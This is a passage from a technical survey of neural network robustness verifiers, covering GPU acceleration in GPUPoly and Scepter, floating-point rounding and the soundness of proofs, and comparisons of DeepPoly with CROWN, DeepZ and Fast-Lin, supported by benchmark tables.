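The position of a patch is also easy to compute, because moving one neuron to the right shifts its patch by the product of the strides of the layers in between. GPUPoly can therefore work out in advance which coefficients it needs, pack them into a small matrix without gaps, and multiply only those. The CPU version of DeepPoly also leaves out zeros, but it stores each remaining coefficient with the number of its neuron. This format is much less suitable for GPUs, which apply the same operation to many neighbouring numbers.

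Residual networks need an extra step because their blocks split into two branches and add the results at the end. GPUPoly goes back through each branch separately and adds the coefficients at the point where the branches split. The two patches of coefficients may have different sizes, so it lines them up before adding them.

None of this helps with fully connected layers. There, the first dependence set is already the whole previous layer.

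### Why GPUPoly's run times vary so much

Müller and colleagues compared GPUPoly with the processor-based version of DeepPoly on 500 test images for each of six networks. GPUPoly ran on an Nvidia V100 and the older version on a 14-core Xeon processor. Both had the same precision. The times are medians per image:

| Network | Training | Processor | GPUPoly | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 6×500 | Standard | 8.3 s | 9.06 ms | 920 |
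| MNIST ConvSuper | Standard | 271 s | 266 ms | 1,020 |
| CIFAR10 6×500 | Standard | 15 s | 8.04 ms | 1,870 |
| MNIST ConvBig | DiffAI | 12 s | 0.537 ms | 22,000 |
| CIFAR10 ConvBig | DiffAI | 38 s | 0.730 ms | 52,000 |
| CIFAR10 ConvLarge | DiffAI | 309 s | 4.54 ms | 68,000 |

The speed-ups in the last column are calculated from the two medians. Müller and colleagues mention a speed-up of up to 250 times on networks with standard training, which doesn't match their own times.

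GPUPoly's speed-up is much larger for networks trained with DiffAI, and the hardware alone can't explain the difference. The older version back-substitutes every neuron that feeds into a ReLU, while GPUPoly skips the stable ones, and DiffAI leaves very few unstable neurons. The 34-layer network with 967,000 neurons in the paper's best-known result, a median of 34.5 ms, was also trained with DiffAI.

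Müller and colleagues did not test that network with other training, but they compared training methods on two smaller networks. ResNet18, the 18-layer network from the previous section, took 17 ms after DiffAI training and 397 seconds after PGD training. ResNetTiny, which has 311,000 neurons, took 4.03 ms after DiffAI training and 11.7 seconds after PGD training, again with a much smaller region for the PGD-trained version.

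The measurements by Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues separate the effect of skipping from everything else. They ran GPUPoly on an Nvidia A100 with and without the check for stable neurons:

| Network | Training | ε | All neurons | Stable neurons skipped | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNetTiny | DiffAI | 0.001 | 3.80 s | 0.194 s | 20 |
| ResNetTiny | PGD | 0.00004 | 3.82 s | 1.11 s | 3.4 |
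| ResNet18 | DiffAI | 0.001 | 97.2 s | 0.218 s | 446 |
| ResNet18 | PGD | 0.00004 | 99.3 s | 36.3 s | 2.7 |
| ResNet34 | DiffAI | 0.001 | 492 s | 0.412 s | 1,200 |

Without skipping, the training method makes almost no difference to run time. With skipping, the ResNet18 trained with DiffAI is more than 160 times faster to verify than the one trained with PGD, even though its ε is 25 times as large. The full analysis of ResNet34 takes over eight minutes, so the fast result depends almost entirely on skipping most of the analysis.

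There are two more reasons to be careful with the figure of 34.5 ms. It is a median, and although GPUPoly finishes most images almost immediately, a few take orders of magnitude longer because many neurons stay undecided. DiffAI training also lowers accuracy a lot. ResNet34 classified only 356 of the first 1,000 CIFAR10 test images correctly, and GPUPoly verified 229 of them. The PGD-trained ResNet18 classified 823 correctly, and GPUPoly verified 648 of them, though with a much smaller ε.

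### Working out the structure once per network

A GPU can also sit idle while it waits for instructions. Before each matrix product, an ordinary implementation uses the CPU to determine which blocks of coefficients belong together, how large the result will be and how to store it. On small networks, these steps may take longer than the arithmetic on the GPU.

Neuton stores the coefficients compactly by dividing them into blocks that match the layers and using a suitable format for each block. For a ReLU layer, it keeps only the diagonal, and for a convolution, it keeps the filter weights once instead of repeating them for every position. Without this compact storage, DeepPoly and similar methods took about three to four times as long.

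Neuton ran DeepPoly on average 13.3 times as fast as ERAN, the original implementation, but only 0.73 times as fast as auto_LiRPA, a hand-written library for computing linear bounds on neural networks. Singh, Sarita and colleagues attribute the gap with auto_LiRPA partly to Neuton's generality, since its programs have to check stopping conditions and handle sparse blocks as they run.

Scepter, which Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues published in November 2026, moves most of these decisions out of the analysis. It can do this because the shapes of the coefficient matrices depend on the network's architecture, while the weights and input region affect only the numbers inside them.

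A small network illustrates this. A convolution of width 3 maps seven inputs to five neurons, a ReLU follows, and a second convolution of width 3 produces three outputs. The expression for each output therefore has three coefficients over the hidden neurons and five over the inputs, whatever the weights are. The storage format is also predictable. The three outputs initially share three filter weights, but each ReLU has its own slope, so after the ReLU step Scepter has to store nine separate numbers.

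Scepter first runs the whole analysis using only shapes. At each step, it computes the shape of the result and records the calculation needed. This produces a program of almost entirely numerical operations that can be reused for other images, regions and even weights, as long as the architecture and batch size stay the same.

One part of back-substitution normally depends on the coefficients' values. Neuton's loop substitutes terms with non-zero coefficients until none are left to substitute. Scepter instead uses the connections between layers to determine which terms could be non-zero, and substitutes all of them. Substituting a term whose coefficient turns out to be zero doesn't change the result. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues prove that the resulting program gives the same bounds as Neuton's in exact arithmetic. Rounding can cause small differences.

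For DeepPoly, Scepter reduced GPU idle time by a factor of 128 compared with Neuton. It also eliminated the 127 copies from the GPU back to the main processor that Neuton made in a typical batch. Peak memory fell by a factor of 3.1 compared with Neuton and 1.4 compared with auto_LiRPA.

Part of the speed-up comes from torch.compile, a standard tool that merges tensor operations. On ten networks, working out the structure in advance made DeepPoly 10.6 times faster, and torch.compile made it another 1.8 times faster. On Neuton's ordinary programs, torch.compile made every run at least 2.2 times slower because the decisions between operations repeatedly split the program into small pieces.

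### How much faster Scepter is

The main test covered eight methods of analysis and 44 networks, from 110 neurons to 13.6 million. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues used L∞ balls around test images, an A100 with 80 GB of memory and a time limit of 1,000 seconds per run. They averaged the speed-ups with a geometric mean, counting only networks that both systems completed. For DeepPoly without skipping, Scepter's speed-ups on the GPU were as follows:

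| Compared with | Under 10,000 neurons | 10,000 to 100,000 | 100,000 to 1 million | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| auto_LiRPA | 8.5 | 2.9 | 1.95 | 5.7 |
| GPUPoly | 6.0 | 6.6 | 9.3 | 6.6 |
| Neuton | 32 | 26 | 31 | 31 |

Because ERAN runs on a CPU, the comparison with Scepter used four CPU cores. Scepter was 87 times faster than ERAN, but only 2.0 times faster than auto_LiRPA on the same hardware. This suggests that much of Scepter's advantage over auto_LiRPA comes from keeping the GPU busy.

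The overall averages mostly reflect small networks, which make up 28 of the 44. Scepter's speedup over auto_LiRPA shrinks from 8.5 to less than 2 as the networks grow. We should expect this if Scepter mainly removes overhead, because large matrix products take a GPU longer, which makes the time between them a smaller share of the total.

The lead over GPUPoly grows instead, but the two programs do slightly different jobs. GPUPoly handles one image at a time and rounds every operation safely, which more than doubles its arithmetic.

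When both systems skip stable neurons, as one would normally want, Scepter's average speedup over GPUPoly falls to 3.5x. GPUPoly was faster on a CIFAR10 network with six layers of 1,024 neurons, taking 4.9 ms against Scepter's 6.2 ms. Scepter works on batches and skips a neuron only if it is stable for every image in the batch, so it may have to back-substitute neurons that GPUPoly can skip.

### ResNet50 and VGG-16

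Scepter also completed the full DeepPoly analysis on two networks too large for the other systems. ResNet50, a residual network for CIFAR10 with 2.94 million neurons, took 190 seconds per image. VGG-16, a convolutional network for the ImageNet collection of photographs, has 13.6 million neurons and took 909 seconds, close to the time limit. The largest network any other system completed with the full analysis was ResNet34.

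To fit such networks into memory, Scepter processes the neurons in groups, as GPUPoly does, and keeps only each group's final bounds.

Skipping stable neurons about halves Scepter's times, to 99 seconds for ResNet50 and 509 seconds for VGG-16. GPUPoly can also finish ResNet50 in this mode, but it takes 664 seconds. Scepter is therefore 6.7 times as fast on that network if one only needs the usual bounds and doesn't need to back-substitute every neuron.

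The regions in these tests were tiny. For ResNet50, ε was 0.00004, about a hundredth of one brightness level in an ordinary 256-level image, and for VGG-16 it was 0.000075. The tests show that the computation is feasible for networks of this size, but results at such small values of ε are weak evidence about robustness to visible changes.

### Splitting the analysis across GPUs

If a network is too large for one GPU, several can be used instead. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) adapted two methods used to train large models to work with auto_LiRPA. They tested both on two GPUs with CROWN, which uses the same kind of back-substitution as DeepPoly. They aimed to save memory and report no speed-up.

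Tensor parallelism divides the weights and the coefficient matrices between GPUs. On a network with 4,096 inputs and one hidden layer of 262,144 neurons, this reduced peak memory per GPU from 26.8 GB to 13.5 GB.

Deeper networks, however, need bounds for neurons inside the divided part, and computing these exactly would require the GPUs to exchange data at every step of back-substitution. Vorobyov and Ilyushin used interval arithmetic for these neurons instead, which keeps the results sound but makes them looser. With layers of 256 neurons, the two methods' bounds agreed almost exactly for the shallowest network they tested. The bounds differed by up to 5.6 for a network twice as deep and by up to 792 for one three times as deep, a gap so large that the looser bounds are unlikely to prove anything.

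Fully sharded data parallelism divides only the weights. Just before a GPU processes a layer, it fetches the missing part of the weight matrix from the other GPU, and it deletes that part afterwards. Each GPU performs the same calculations as it would without sharding, so the bounds are identical to the last bit.

The saving is smaller because each GPU still holds the full coefficient matrices. For four layers of 8,192 neurons, peak memory fell from 14.8 GB to 9.8 GB, and for eight layers of 4,096 it fell from 16.7 GB to 10.2 GB. At widths of 1,024 or less, the saving was negligible. Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured a saving of about a third for four layers, although their formula predicts at most about a fifth. They suspect that the single-GPU version has extra overhead, so other implementations may benefit less. With more GPUs, each one would hold less of the weights, but the coefficient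 matrices would stay the same size.

Giving each GPU a different group of neurons to back-substitute might increase speed more. The rows of the coefficient matrix are independent, so this would divide both the arithmetic and the matrix among the GPUs without changing the bounds. However, each GPU would need access to all the weights, and the GPUs would have to exchange concrete bounds after every layer. Vorobyov and Ilyushin did not test this.

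### Does the cubic growth remain?

GPUs and better programs don't reduce the number of multiplications for fully connected layers. This can be hard to notice from the running time on narrow layers. When the width of a five-layer MNIST network doubles from 100 to 200, GPUPoly's time without skipping rises only from 1.09 to 1.22 ms, because the GPU still has spare capacity.

The growth returns once the layers are wide enough to keep the GPU busy. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues tested two CIFAR10 networks that both have six hidden layers, one with 500 neurons per layer and the other with 1,024. The operation count from the previous section predicts that the second should take 5.3 times as much work. These are the times per image for DeepPoly without skipping:

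| System | Width 500 | Width 1,024 | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuton | 10.8 ms | 21.0 ms | 1.9 |
| auto_LiRPA | 5.96 ms | 15.9 ms | 2.7 |
| GPUPoly | 3.13 ms | 9.02 ms | 2.9 |
| Scepter | 1.30 ms | 6.34 ms | 4.9 |

Scepter is the fastest at both widths, but its run time also rises most steeply. With most of the overhead gone, its run time is close to the time expected from the number of multiplications.

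Stopping back-substitution after a fixed number of layers makes the cost grow with depth in proportion to L instead of L². Each remaining step still multiplies two N × N matrices, so the cost remains cubic in the width N. Stopping early avoids this cubic growth only if it happens before the first such multiplication, which amounts to using interval arithmetic.

Skipping stable neurons may or may not change how fast the cost grows with width. If a fixed share of each layer is unstable, the cost is still cubic, with a smaller constant. If the number of unstable neurons stayed the same as layers became wider, only that many rows would need back-substitution, and the cost would grow with N². None of the measurements above test this, because they don't count unstable neurons in networks of different widths with the same training and region.

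Two of the methods do reduce the growth to N² for a fixed input size. CROWN-IBP achieves this by back-substituting only the outputs, whose number doesn't depend on the width. ReuseCert appears to do it by keeping expressions over the inputs. If it does, each new layer takes about 2N²d multiplications for one bound per neuron, because the lower and upper expressions need separate matrix products. We can check this against the times Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues measured in Scepter:

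| Network | Hidden layers | ReuseCert time relative to DeepPoly, by the count | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, width 500 | 6 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| MNIST, width 1,024 | 3 | 1.21 | 1.19 |
| CIFAR10, width 500 | 6 | 1.51 | 1.49 |
| CIFAR10, width 1,024 | 6 | 1.20 | 1.19 |

The agreement is very close. ReuseCert's quadratic growth is no advantage at these widths, since it is slower than DeepPoly on three of the four networks. It saves substantial computation only when the layers are much wider than the input. With six layers of 2,000 neurons and 784 inputs, it should need about a third of DeepPoly's multiplications. But CROWN-IBP and ReuseCert both give looser bounds than DeepPoly, so for wide dense layers they prove fewer properties in exchange for the slower growth in computation.

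## Rounding errors and the strength of the guarantee

The soundness proof for back-substitution assumes that the verifier and the network both calculate with real numbers. Computers use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits, so they round the result of almost every operation. A network that is provably robust over the real numbers may therefore still give a different label to an input in the verified region when it runs on a computer.

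### Why the order of a sum matters

The 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal ones, and the 64-bit format keeps 53. Near 100 million, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 8 apart, so the computed value of 4 + 4 + 100,000,000 depends on the order of addition. Adding the two 4s first gives 8 and then 100,000,008, which is exact. Starting with 100,000,000 + 4 gives 100,000,004, which the format can't represent, so the computer rounds it back to 100,000,000. Adding the other 4 gives 100,000,000 again for the same reason.

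Neural networks consist largely of long sums, and the order in which the terms are added depends on the software and hardware. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, point out that fast algorithms for convolutions rearrange the arithmetic and give slightly different outputs. Rounding can also break a property of a single function. SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1), never decreases over the real numbers, but in 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 to about 0.93749994 when x rises from 15 to 15.000003.

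Errors of this size rarely matter unless a margin is very close to zero. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) looked for false proofs from a verifier that uses exact arithmetic to bound how fast a network's outputs can change. On three ordinary image classifiers running at 32 bits, the search found false proofs only for regions with a radius between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, and none at the radii people normally use. After Murray deliberately altered the weights, the search refuted 24 of 9,549 proofs on MNIST and 370 proofs, or 7.9%, on CIFAR10, all at the normal radii. More careful arithmetic in the verifier would not have helped, because the verifier made no rounding errors.

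A verifier therefore has to allow for rounding twice, in its own calculations and in the network's.

### DeepPoly's interval coefficients

In the 2019 paper, Singh and colleagues replace each coefficient and constant in a symbolic bound with an interval [w⁻, w⁺]. Every operation rounds the lower end down and the upper end up, so the interval always contains the exact value. With three decimal digits, for example, a slope of 2/3 becomes [0.666, 0.667].

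Back-substitution chooses bounds by the sign of each coefficient, which is clear if both ends of the coefficient's interval have the same sign. But suppose two paths through the network contribute 2/3 and −2/3 to the coefficient of a neuron x in [0, 5]. The exact coefficient is 0, but its computed interval is [−0.001, 0.001], so the sign is uncertain. DeepPoly then stops tracing this term and uses the concrete bounds of x. The term lies between −0.005 and 0.005, so a lower bound on the whole expression uses −0.005. This ignores how x depends on earlier neurons, but usually loses little precision because the coefficient is so close to zero.

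For sigmoid and tanh, a line that should stay on one side of the curve may also cross it after rounding. Singh and colleagues say this happens often when the region is small. DeepPoly checks for this and uses constant bounds if the line crosses.

Rounding outward ensures that the interval contains the result of adding the terms in the verifier's order, but not necessarily in any other order. In the example above, if the verifier adds the 4s first, no rounding occurs, so the interval contains only 100,000,008. A network that adds the 4s to 100,000,000 one at a time gets 100,000,000, which is outside the interval.

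### GPUPoly's allowance for other orders

GPUPoly therefore replaces each term of a sum with the interval between its two neighbouring floating-point numbers before adding. In the example, 100,000,000 becomes [99,999,992, 100,000,008]. The total then lies in [99,999,992, 100,000,024], which contains both results.

Müller and colleagues intend this allowance to cover every order of addition, but it doesn't always. With five 4s instead of two, adding the 4s first gives a lower bound of 100,000,008 even after the widening. A network that starts with 100,000,000 loses every 4 and ends at 100,000,000, which is below that bound. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) proves that closely related error terms in DeepZ, a verifier that uses zonotopes, also miss some orders. According to the paper, ERAN's original DeepPoly uses such terms too.

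Together, the interval coefficients and the allowance double GPUPoly's memory use and more than double its arithmetic. GPUPoly also can't use the standard libraries for matrix multiplication, since they don't round outward.

The allowance can cost proofs as well. GPUPoly's guarantee is for the precision in which it runs, so a 64-bit analysis is about a 64-bit network. Murray tested both precisions on five fully connected networks. The table shows the share of test images that the network classified correctly and GPUPoly verified:

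| Data | 64-bit | 32-bit | 32-bit, optimistic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.09% | 90.46% | 96.73% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 49.43% | 0.02% | 17.49% |
| CIFAR10 | 41.26% | 0.02% | 3.00% |
| EMNIST-ByClass (letters and digits) | 74.46% | 0.00% | 52.13% |
| EMNIST-Balanced (letters and digits) | 54.54% | 0.00% | 0.69% |

Allowing for rounding eliminated no proofs at 64 bits, but at 32 bits it eliminated almost all of them on four of the five networks. Part of the loss comes from GPUPoly's own 32-bit calculations. For the last column, Murray kept those calculations at 64 bits and allowed only for 32-bit rounding in the network's products. This leaves out some of the error from additions, so the results are not sound for 32-bit networks, but they are an upper estimate of what GPUPoly's approach could prove.

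The losses are large because GPUPoly widens every product, and these small additions add up during back-substitution. The losses may be larger in wider networks. Both EMNIST networks have eight hidden layers and were tested at the same ε, but EMNIST-Balanced has 512 neurons in every layer, while most layers of EMNIST-ByClass have 128. In the optimistic estimate, 1.3% of the verified images remained verified for the wider network, compared with 70% for the narrower one. The two networks also differ in their classes and training data, so this is only weak evidence about width.

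The loss is avoidable. Murray's own verifier bounds the total rounding error in the outputs and requires the margin to exceed that bound. In its most precise mode, it kept at least 98.3% of its verified images on four networks and 76.6% on the CIFAR10 network. However, all five networks were trained for this kind of verifier, so the comparison may disadvantage GPUPoly.

### The theoretical and the deployed network

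Szász and colleagues distinguish between the theoretical network, a function over the real numbers, and the deployed network, which computes that function on a particular system. The deployed network's output depends on the number format, the hardware, the software library and the order of operations. If that order varies from run to run, the same input can produce different outputs. A verifier may be sound for the theoretical network but not for the deployed one.

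To test this, Szász and colleagues took an MNIST network trained to be robust at ε = 0.1 and altered it to work normally in some environments and misclassify almost every image in others. One version fails at 32-bit precision, where its accuracy is 0.11%, compared with 98.11% at 64 bits. Three others, called Order1, Order2 and Order3, are sensitive to the order of operations. They ran these three in eight environments, combining two software libraries, a CPU or a GPU, and batches of one or ten images. Changing only the batch size sometimes switched Order1 between normal and faulty behaviour.

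They then ran the verifiers on the first 100 test images:

| Network | Where it failed | DeepPoly | DeepZ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 96% | 94% |
| Precision | At 32 bits | 96% | 94% |
| Order1 | 5 of 8 environments | 0% | 0% |
| Order2 | 1 of 8 environments | 0% | 0% |
| Order3 | None of the 8 | 96% | 94% |

The precision-sensitive network misclassifies nearly every image at 32 bits, but both verifiers reported the same robustness for it as for the original. ERAN ran both analyses at 64 bits, where the network behaves normally, so the results would have misled anyone who relied on them for a 32-bit deployment.

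The 0% results on Order1 and Order2 are the right answers for deployment. Several other verifiers, including β-CROWN and MIPVerify, reported 97% on Order2. Szász and colleagues suggest that DeepPoly and DeepZ did better because their intervals are wider or because they happened to add the terms in a different order, and they call this luck. That seems a little harsh if the wider intervals were the reason, since they exist to absorb rounding errors, but Order3 shows that they aren't always wide enough. Some orders of addition can trigger Order3's faulty behaviour, though none of the eight environments used one. Every verifier in the study missed it, including RefinePoly, which builds on DeepPoly.

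These results show that even when a verifier handles its own rounding carefully, its proofs may not hold for every deployment. The results are consistent with DeepPoly's soundness over the real numbers. In exact arithmetic, the precision-sensitive network and Order3 both behave normally, so DeepPoly's proofs about the theoretical networks were correct.

Szász and colleagues built these networks to mislead verifiers, so the study also doesn't show how often rounding invalidates proofs for ordinary networks. They note that the alterations would be easy to detect, and Murray found no false proofs at normal radii without altering the weights. This suggests that the risk is small for a network one has trained oneself. The risk is more serious for a network from an untrusted source, where a proof of robustness may be the main reason for accepting it.

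### What a guarantee for deployment would require

The simplest case is a system that always uses the same number format, rounding rule and order of operations. Szász and colleagues prove that, for sums, interval arithmetic is sound if it uses the same order and precision as the system. The verifier would need these details, and the user could not change the library, the hardware or perhaps the batch size without checking the proof again.

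If the order can vary, the verifier has to cover every possible order. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the order with the smallest or largest result is NP-hard, and they show that simple rules such as adding the largest numbers first don't always find it. But a sound bound doesn't need the exact extremes. With rounding to the nearest number, a classical result limits the error of a sum of n numbers, in any order, to about

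(n − 1)·u·Σ|xᵢ|,

where u is 2⁻²⁴ for the 32-bit format. For 100,000,000 and five 4s this is about 30, enough to cover the 20 that the bad order loses. The drawback is that n is large in wide layers, so the allowance grows with width and could cost many proofs. Murray's verifier relies on error bounds of this type.

Murray found that TensorFlow, a common machine-learning library, replaces extremely small 32-bit results with zero. Standard error bounds don't allow for this, so they need an extra term, though it is tiny at 32-bit precision.

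One could avoid such assumptions by verifying the program that runs the network. Manino and colleagues tested eight general software verifiers on 912 C programs, which ranged from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. On average, the verifiers answered correctly for 11% of the programs, answered incorrectly for 3%, and reached no verdict on the rest. This approach is not yet practical for the networks that DeepPoly can handle.

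### Which implementations guard against rounding

| Implementation | Protection against rounding |
|---|---|
| ERAN's DeepPoly | Interval coefficients, outward rounding and extra error terms, at 64 bits |
| GPUPoly | Interval coefficients, outward rounding and wider terms, at 32 or 64 bits |
| auto_LiRPA | None |
| Scepter | None established; its equivalence proof assumes exact arithmetic |

Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues' proof for Scepter covers only exact arithmetic, so it does not show that the bounds remain valid after rounding. Scepter calculates with PyTorch's ordinary tensor operations, which round to the nearest floating-point number instead of rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up.

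Speed comparisons often mix the two groups. When Scepter is faster than GPUPoly or ERAN, part of the difference comes from the work those programs do to keep their proofs valid despite rounding errors. GPUPoly's comparison with CROWN-IBP has the same problem because, as Müller and colleagues note, CROWN-IBP is not sound for floating-point arithmetic. The comparison between Scepter and auto_LiRPA is fairer in this respect.

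A verifier that doesn't account for rounding errors still gives good evidence of robustness if its lower bound on the margin is well above zero and the network has no unusually large intermediate values. If the bound is barely positive, rounding could have changed its sign, so it makes sense to repeat the analysis with GPUPoly or ERAN.

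## Comparison with other incomplete verifiers

The verifiers most similar to DeepPoly also replace each unstable ReLU with straight lines, but differ in which lines they use and which neurons they trace back to the inputs. Tang (2022), in *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods*, describes several of them as one algorithm that varies in how many layers back it substitutes when bounding each layer. If that number is zero for every layer, the algorithm is plain interval propagation. If it substitutes back to the inputs only for the output layer, it is CROWN-IBP. If it does so for every layer, it is Fast-Lin or CROWN, depending on which lines it uses.

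For an unstable neuron with y = ReLU(x) and x in [l, u], the choices are:

| Verifier | Lower line | Upper line | Traced back to the inputs | Growth with width N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval propagation | 0 | u | Nothing | N² |
| CROWN-IBP | 0 or x | u(x − l)/(u − l) | Outputs | N² |
| DeepZ | ux/(u − l) | u(x − l)/(u − l) | Nothing (works forward) | Up to N³ |
| Fast-Lin | ux/(u − l) | u(x − l)/(u − l) | All neurons | N³ |
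| CROWN, DeepPoly | 0 or x | u(x − l)/(u − l) | All neurons | N³ |

### Zonotopes and Fast-Lin

A zonotope verifier writes each neuron as a constant plus a weighted sum of error terms, each between −1 and 1. The input has one term per pixel. Later neurons share these terms, so x and −x cancel when the network adds them, which doesn't happen with intervals. An affine layer only recombines the weights. An unstable ReLU, whose input can be negative or positive, needs one new error term to cover the gap between its lower and upper bounding lines. The new term has a fixed weight, so the lines must be parallel. For x in [−2, 2], the rule is y = 0.5x + 0.5 + 0.5e, where e is the new term.

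Each layer takes N² multiplications per error term. If a fixed share of the neurons is unstable, the number of terms grows in proportion to the width N, so the total work is cubic in N, as it is for DeepPoly.

AI2, the first of these verifiers, uses a general-purpose zonotope library that treats ReLU like an if-statement. It cuts the zonotope into a part with x ≥ 0 and a part with x < 0, sets the neuron to 0 in the second part, and joins the two. Cutting and joining usually produce shapes that are not zonotopes, so AI2 has to enlarge them into zonotopes, which loses precision each time. *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2018) introduced DeepZ, which instead bounds ReLU directly between two parallel lines and also handles sigmoid and tanh.

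Fast-Lin bounds each ReLU with the same two lines as DeepZ but uses back-substitution. Singh and colleagues note that the two methods have the same precision on fully connected ReLU networks. Fast-Lin did not support convolutional layers or guard against rounding errors.

DeepZ's parallelogram always has twice the area of the triangle that encloses ReLU most tightly. The area of DeepPoly's shape is between one and two times the triangle's, and is twice as large only if u = −l. For the input interval [−1, 3], the areas are 3 for DeepZ, 2 for DeepPoly and 1.5 for the triangle.

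### Why CROWN and DeepPoly give the same bounds

CROWN appeared in November 2018, two months before DeepPoly, and came from a different group, at UCLA, MIT and IBM. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) designed it to bound any activation function with a pair of lines. Their paper, *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, describes the method using matrices rather than abstract domains, but on ReLU networks the calculation is the same as DeepPoly's.

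The two methods must produce the same bounds because they use the same lines and the same substitutions. Both use the lowest valid upper line, which left no real choice. For the lower line, both allow a single line through the origin and pick the slope that minimises the area between it and the upper line. Both then back-substitute from every layer.

One small difference remains. If u = −l exactly, the two candidate areas are equal, and DeepPoly uses the line 0 while CROWN uses x. This should almost never happen in a trained network, but it does happen in the twelve-variable network that Singh and colleagues used to explain DeepPoly, because x₃ and x₄ both range over [−2, 2]. With CROWN's choice,

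x₇ = x₅ + x₆ ≥ x₃ + x₄ = 2x₁ ≥ −2.

Neuron x₇ is then unstable, and the lower bound on the margin falls from 1 to −1, so the proof fails. With other weights, the line x would be better, so DeepPoly's convention isn't better in general.

The methods differ for sigmoid and tanh. DeepPoly uses the smaller of the slopes at the two ends of the interval, while CROWN uses tangents found by binary search. Zhang, Weng and colleagues also tried quadratic bounds, and CROWN covers regions other than L∞ balls.

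The CROWN paper measures how much the flexible lower line improves on Fast-Lin by comparing the largest ε each method could prove, averaged over 100 images. On an MNIST network with layers of 1,024 neurons, the average rose from 0.0082 with Fast-Lin to 0.0100 with CROWN, or 21%. On a deeper CIFAR10 network, it rose by 26%. CROWN took 3.6 seconds on the first network and 16.7 on the second, compared with 1.5 and 9.0 for Fast-Lin. One would expect it to take about twice as long, because Fast-Lin's parallel lines give the lower and upper bounds the same coefficients, so it needs only one matrix product where CROWN and DeepPoly need two.

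### The 2019 evaluation on fully connected networks

Singh and colleagues compared DeepPoly with AI2, Fast-Lin and DeepZ in the 2019 paper. They took the first 100 test images of MNIST and of CIFAR10, removed those the network misclassified, and measured the share of the rest that each verifier could prove robust for a given ε. The networks had 610 to 88,500 hidden units.

They ran all four verifiers only on the smallest MNIST network, on a single processor thread because AI2 can't make efficient use of several. DeepPoly was the fastest and proved the most. AI2 was the slowest and proved the least. DeepZ proved exactly as much as Fast-Lin and was up to 2.5 times faster, so the remaining tests compared only DeepPoly and DeepZ:

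| Fully connected network | Hidden units | ε | DeepZ | DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST FFNNMed | 1,810 | 0.01 | 46% | 69% |
| MNIST FFNNBig | 4,106 | 0.01 | 58% | 79% |
| MNIST, sigmoid | 3,010 | 0.03 | 23% | 80% |
| MNIST, tanh | 3,010 | 0.015 | 1% | 94% |
| CIFAR10 FFNNSmall | 610 | 0.001 | 42% | 65% |
| CIFAR10 FFNNMed | 1,810 | 0.001 | 33% | 53% |
| CIFAR10 FFNNBig | 7,178 | 0.001 | 64% | 84% |

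DeepPoly was also faster on all of these networks, by up to four times on the MNIST FFNNMed and up to seven times on the CIFAR10 FFNNSmall. The gain in precision grows from layer to layer because a tighter relaxation leaves fewer neurons unstable in later layers. Singh and colleagues counted the unstable neurons on two MNIST networks, and DeepPoly had fewer than DeepZ at every ε.

### Two exceptions on convolutional networks

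The results on large convolutional networks were less one-sided:

| Network | ε | DeepZ verified | DeepPoly verified | DeepZ time | DeepPoly time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST ConvBig | 0.1 | 97% | 97% | 5 s | 50 s |
| MNIST ConvBig | 0.2 | 79% | 78% | 7 s | 61 s |
| MNIST ConvBig | 0.3 | 37% | 43% | 17 s | 88 s |
| MNIST ConvSuper | 0.1 | 97% | 97% | 133 s | 400 s |
| CIFAR10 ConvBig | 0.006 | 50% | 52% | 39 s | 322 s |
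| CIFAR10 ConvBig | 0.008 | 33% | 40% | 46 s | 331 s |

DeepPoly was three to ten times slower than DeepZ here. Singh and colleagues attribute this to the many zero weights in convolutional layers, which DeepZ's representation could exploit better. Unstable neurons probably matter too, because DeepZ adds an error term only for an unstable neuron, while the 2019 version of DeepPoly back-substituted every neuron that fed into a ReLU. This would explain why DeepZ's time on the MNIST ConvBig more than tripled between ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.3, while DeepPoly's less than doubled. Both weaknesses were in DeepPoly's implementation, and GPUPoly avoids them.

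The paper's own results contradict its statement that DeepPoly is "always more precise than all three competing tools" on its benchmarks. DeepZ verified 79% on the MNIST ConvBig network at ε = 0.2, while DeepPoly verified 78%. DeepZ was also slightly ahead on a smaller MNIST network for ε up to 0.10 and on a smaller CIFAR10 network at ε = 0.008.

Singh and colleagues give no reason, but a possible one is that DeepPoly's relaxation, though smaller in area, doesn't lie inside DeepZ's. On [−1, 3], DeepPoly's lower line is x and DeepZ's is 0.75x. DeepPoly's line is higher for positive x, but at x = −1 it allows y to be as low as −1, while DeepZ's allows only −0.75. DeepZ therefore does better if the proof depends only on the lower bound of y.

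All three cases also involve networks trained with DiffAI, which uses zonotopes during training and may therefore tend to produce networks on which zonotope analysis is tight. The lead was tiny on ConvBig, where one percentage point is a single image, and it disappeared at larger ε. On the smaller MNIST network, DeepPoly verified 70% at ε = 0.12 and DeepZ verified 53%.

### GPUPoly against CROWN-IBP

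Müller and colleagues compared GPUPoly, which has the same precision as DeepPoly, with CROWN-IBP on all 10,000 test images of each collection. These are six of their ten networks:

| Network | Training | ε | Classified correctly | CROWN-IBP verified | GPUPoly verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 6×500 | Standard | 0.031 | 9,844 | 0 | 7,291 |
| MNIST ConvSuper | Standard | 0.031 | 9,901 | 0 | 8,885 |
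| MNIST ConvBig | DiffAI | 0.3 | 9,703 | 5,312 | 8,809 |
| CIFAR10 ConvBig | DiffAI | 0.031 | 4,599 | 1,654 | 2,650 |
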